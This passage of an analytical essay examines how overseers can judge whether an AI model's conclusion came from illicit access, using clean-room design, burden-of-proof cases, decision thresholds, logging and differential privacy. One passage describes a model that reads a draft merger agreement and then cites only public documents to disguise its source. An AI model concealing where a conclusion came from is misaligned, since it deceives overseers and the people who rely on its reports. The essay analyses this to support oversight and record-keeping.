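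Companies that expect to be accused of copying sometimes use clean-room design. In the 1980s, makers of IBM-compatible computers needed software that behaved like IBM's without copying it. One group of engineers studied IBM's code and wrote a description of what it did, and a second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. Lawyers checked what passed between the two groups. Any similarity to IBM's code had to come from the description or the demands of the task.

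The method can also help after an accusation. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying the low-level instructions inside its processors. NEC clearly had access, because one of its engineers had studied Intel's instructions. NEC then had an outside engineer write a new set in a clean room, and his version also resembled Intel's. The judge treated this as compelling evidence that the hardware and the task accounted for the similarities.

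Anthropic or a critic could try the same with ART by giving Anthropic's brief and database to another developer's model, which should never have received Mestre's chats. The model would need a training cutoff before September 23, 2026, and no access to web search, or it might find the announcement. Like any clean re-run, this could show that the discovery was possible without the drafts, but not that Claude made it that way.

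An easier test would use Claude itself. The tester could show it stretches of DNA from other viruses, some with artificial repeat arrays inserted beside an enzyme's gene. If Claude flagged 45 out of 50 arrays that nobody had described, there would be no need for a special explanation of how it noticed the one in ART. If it flagged only two, Mestre's suspicion would become much more serious. The test would not show why the agent picked that enzyme, so the tester would still need the search logs.

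### Credit for work that everyone can read

A model's developer can also treat earlier researchers unfairly without illicit access. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relies. Douglas, Gross and colleagues set out the committee's view in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

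Mathematicians can investigate that complaint without server logs by checking which of the proof's ideas appear in the published papers. Independent derivation is also a weaker excuse than in trade-secret law, because scholars expect authors to cite important earlier results even if they didn't use them. OpenAI could have looked up the published work, whereas Anthropic could not have cited drafts it had never seen. Adding the missing credit would not affect the proof's correctness. If Anthropic had trained Claude on Mestre's private drafts without permission, a citation would not remedy the breach.

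## Who should have to prove where a conclusion came from?

Evidence may never settle the dispute over Claude's viral enzymes. Mestre can't see Anthropic's training data, and Anthropic would have trouble proving that no trace of his drafts reached the model. If neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses.

### Presuming honest inference

One position is that overseers should presume a model reached its conclusion by legitimate inference until someone shows that it had illicit access to the information. People build forecasting models to get surprising answers right, so a rule that treats accuracy as suspicious would most often flag the best reasoning. In the first merger example, a model that had not read the draft would reach 90% in 5 out of 100 such cases, and a better model would do so in 30. If the firm set aside every such forecast until somebody proved that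 the model had not read the draft, switching to the better model would make it set aside six times as many legitimate forecasts.

Developers would also adapt. If a model is investigated whenever it gives a probability of 90%, its developer can train it to say 70% instead, which protects the developer but makes the model less useful to everyone else.

Proving that a conclusion had a clean source can also be practically impossible. The firm would have to show that nobody pasted a hint into the prompt, that no search result revealed the merger, and that the draft did not appear anywhere in trillions of words of training text. Alchian could not have met this standard for his lithium memo. He worked among people who knew the secret, and he could not have proved that none of them had given him a hint.

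### Putting the burden on whoever has the records

The opposing position is that developers and deployers should have to show that a conclusion came from a legitimate source, because nobody else can. Even good tests can rarely show that a single document was in a model's training text, but the developer can search that text directly. Making the accuser prove access also rewards bad record-keeping, since a firm that keeps no logs can hardly ever lose. A firm that expects to have to prove its sources will keep logs, and keeping them is far easier than reconstructing them from outside.

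French legislators are considering such a rule for copyright, after talks between copyright owners and AI companies failed. According to a summary from the French Sénat, the aim is to correct an imbalance of information between the two sides. Under the June version of the bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some sign from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could then try to prove otherwise.

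An opinion piece in Journal du Net, *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), objects that this would require proving a negative, which it calls impossible, and lead to more lawsuits. *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) reports that a committee adopted a compromise amendment on November 18. The next day, the lower house ran out of time before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

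The objection overstates the difficulty for a provider that can search its own training data. It is stronger when the output is the only evidence of access, and then much depends on what courts consider plausible. A model that recites a page of a novel was very probably trained on it, but one that reaches the same conclusion as an unpublished report may only have had the same facts.

### Compelled testimony and a second search

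American prosecutors can force a reluctant witness to testify by promising not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. They may not even use it as a lead to other evidence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that if prosecutors later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony."

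The burden shifts once the witness shows that he or she testified under immunity on related matters, regardless of how strong the government's case is. If the same rule applied to AI, a firm would have to prove where a forecast came from if a log entry showed that the model had opened the deal folder, but never just because the forecast was accurate. The ban on leads is also useful, because a model that has read the draft can use it to decide which public filings to look up. A forecast that cites only those filings would still derive from the draft.

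Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because only prosecutors can trace how information moved through their own offices. If the witness had no evidence to the contrary, he wrote, the government could meet its burden "by mere assertion." Even an honest prosecutor could not be certain what hundreds of employees had done with the testimony. Anthropic's statement that it did not train on user transcripts is a similar assertion, which may well be true but which outsiders cannot check. Putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves little if the developer can meet it without producing records.

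A later case concerned an unlawful search. In April 1983, federal agents watched suspected drug dealers drive two vehicles into and out of a warehouse in South Boston. The vehicles turned out to contain marijuana. Agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left. About eight hours later, they got a warrant without telling the magistrate about the break-in, then returned and seized 270 bales.

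In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that prosecutors could use bales that agents had seen during an illegal break-in if the later search under a warrant was genuinely independent of the first. The Court reasoned that excluding the bales would leave the police worse off than if they had never broken in. The second search would not be independent if what the agents saw during the first had prompted them to seek the warrant or had influenced the magistrate. The trial judge had never determined whether the agents would have sought a warrant without the break-in, so the Court sent the case back.

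A clean re-run can fail in the same two ways. Suppose the firm discovers that its model read the draft, and asks a second model, which has only public documents, whether those two manufacturers will merge. The second model hasn't seen the draft, but the firm asked about that pair because of it. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 listed companies, so knowing which pair to ask about is a large part of the discovery. The firm would have a much better claim to an independent source if the second model had screened all 500 companies, on a schedule set the month before, and picked out the same pair.

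Marshall dissented again. The same team had made both searches and had taken no step toward a warrant before the break-in, so only the agents' word supported the claim that the searches were independent. He wanted verifiable facts, and thought the clearest case of independence was a separate investigation shielded from what the first had found. The majority replied that judges need not believe implausible assurances. Marshall's standard is easier to apply to AI than to police work, because software can record when each run began and what it received.

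### Rebuilding a case to hide its source

Investigators can also find a clean source to conceal the original one. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) calls this parallel construction and gives a hypothetical example. The government learns of an offense through a secret surveillance program, then asks a Dallas police officer to follow the suspect's car until the suspect commits a traffic violation. The officer questions her, and the government later pretends that the case began with the traffic stop.

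In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts, and that agents learned to "recreate" the investigative trail. Human Rights Watch examined 95 criminal cases and concluded that the practice was frequent, possibly daily. The evidence can't support a precise figure, because cases where agents successfully hid the source of a tip can't be counted.

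The second investigation may look much like the one in *Murray*, but the judges in *Murray* knew about the break-in. A judge who never hears of the first search cannot ask whether the second was independent. Officials who expect to hide an unlawful search also have less reason to avoid one.

After reading a draft merger agreement, a model could take only seconds to find public documents that point to the merger and write a report citing only those. Every citation would be genuine, and a re-run with the same public documents would probably reach the same conclusion. An overseer should therefore ask for the logs of the whole session and every earlier run, to see whether the model found the public documents before or after it read the draft.

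Some sources deserve protection. Human Rights Watch wants defendants to learn the full origins of the cases against them, but accepts special procedures for classified material and for informants who could be in danger. An AI company could similarly protect its trade secrets by showing its records to an independent reviewer in confidence.

### How sure an overseer has to be

An overseer usually has to act before anyone has proved anything. Let *p* be the probability that a conclusion came from illicit access, *F* the cost of a false alarm (treating an honest conclusion as tainted) and *M* the cost of a miss (accepting a tainted one). Treating the conclusion as tainted is a mistake only if it was honest, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Accepting it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Treating it as tainted is therefore cheaper when

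*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The suspicion in the first merger example was about 16%, so the firm would use the forecast. If only two of 100 clean re-runs had reached 90%, the suspicion would have been about 32% and the firm would have set the forecast aside.

The threshold depends on what the overseer is deciding, as these invented costs show:

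| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model's file access while someone reads the logs | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Keep the forecast out of a trading decision | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Remove a score from a public ranking | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Publicly accuse a developer of theft | 19 | 1 | 95% |

A 16% suspicion of illicit access justifies suspending access and reading the logs, but none of the other steps. A tainted conclusion can also still be true. If a model learns from a stolen file that a dam is about to fail, officials should evacuate the valley and deal with the theft afterwards.

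The formula also gives the value of an investigation. At 16%, accepting the forecast has an expected loss of 0.16 × 4 = 0.64, so a check that would settle the matter is worthwhile if its burden is less than 0.64 on the same scale. Such a check is most valuable at the threshold, where either choice has an expected loss of 0.8.

All of this requires an estimate of *p*, which depends on how well an honest model could have done. People may also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A firm that profits from its model's forecasts will consider false alarms expensive, while other investors bear much of the cost of a missed case of illicit access, so the firm should not be the only one to set the threshold.

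### Records to require in advance

A clean source is much easier to prove if someone has planned for it. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (July 2026), Michael, Griswold and other lawyers at the firm Skadden set out what financial firms can do. They write that no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. But brokers and investment advisers must already have policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, and the SEC can act against a firm with weak controls even if nobody traded.

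Michael and colleagues recommend an inventory of restricted data. For each dataset, the firm would record its source, the limits on its use, the securities it affects, the people and systems allowed to see it, and the date it arrived. They want the date because old information is less likely to be material, but the date could also help clear a forecast that the model made before the data arrived.

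They also suggest separating data by deal team, company or contract, and limiting which models can reach each part. If agents working on several deals save what they learn in a shared knowledge base, a model working for one client can learn another client's secret. Limits on which employees can use each model matter too, because an employee who isn't allowed to open a file could otherwise question a model that has read it.

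Finally, the firm should log the model's outputs and watch for AI-informed trades in companies connected to restricted information. Michael and colleagues think that techniques for explaining a model's decisions could help show that a trade was not based on such information, though they concede that these techniques may not be a complete solution. Models often leave out their sources, so a log of the files the model opened would be better evidence.

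The legal standard is reasonableness, which depends partly on what other firms do, and industry practice is still developing. This standard keeps a careful firm from being liable for every failure, but it could also excuse poor logs if most firms keep them.

Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them, much as the court in *Adler* inferred use of a tip from possession of it. Suppose logs are missing in 30% of cases of illicit access and 2% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 15, so a missing log raises a 3% probability of illicit access to about 32%. But if a firm deletes every log after a week, a missing log is equally likely either way and isn't evidence of illicit access. In that case, the overseer needs to have announced a rule beforehand that whoever had to keep the record loses if it is missing.

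The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a summary of a March 2026 resolution, says that if an AI provider has not fully met its transparency duties, courts should presume it used protected works unless it proves otherwise. In the resolution itself, the European Parliament (2026) asks for an itemized list of every protected work used in training and detailed records of web crawling. Basing the presumption on unmet transparency duties seems fairer than basing it on output alone, because a provider controls its records but cannot prevent a capable model from reaching the same conclusion as somebody else.

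The duty to prove where a conclusion came from has to fall on whoever holds the relevant records. In the merger case, the investment firm can show what its model opened but not what the developer trained it on, and the developer cannot see the firm's shared folder.

### Learning from a document without keeping it

Rules written for files may not suit training data. Under interim guidance issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2024, an agency that buys a commercial AI model has not "collected" the model's training data if it cannot access that data in its original form. But if the agency trains the model further on protected information about Americans, it must follow its rules on keeping, searching and sharing such information.

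Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), argues that these rules make sense for databases but not for models, because training adjusts a model's numerical weights instead of storing copies. For example, the Defense Department may generally keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. An agency can delete an old document from a database, but reliably removing its influence from a model requires retraining. Feldman would exempt models whose developers can show that they do not memorize protected information, and would apply the rules to what users see. Feldman warns that the current guidance pushes agencies toward commercial models that they cannot inspect.

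Feldman concedes the objection that models sometimes memorize and reproduce passages from their training text, especially repeated or unusual ones, but considers the risk manageable with output filters, adversarial testing and noise added during training.

That may be enough to protect privacy, but filters don't show where a conclusion came from. A model trained on the draft agreement could forecast a 90% chance of a merger without reproducing any of the agreement's text. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with twin models, a single article stating an outcome moved forecasts about a quarter of the way toward it. Blocking the companies' names would only remove a clue to the forecast's source.

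Adding noise during training, a technique called differential privacy, can do more because it limits each document's influence. In its strict form, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.5 and a model trained without a draft has a 5% chance of giving a 90% forecast, training on the draft as well could raise that chance to at most about 8%. A developer could offer this limit as proof that the forecast hardly depended on the draft.

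The guarantee weakens quickly when several documents contain the same secret. With ten such documents, the factor could be as high as 148, which is too large to be a useful limit. Stronger protection usually makes a model less accurate. A dated list of the training documents would still be useful in that case, and a developer can make one whether or not the model retains any of their text.
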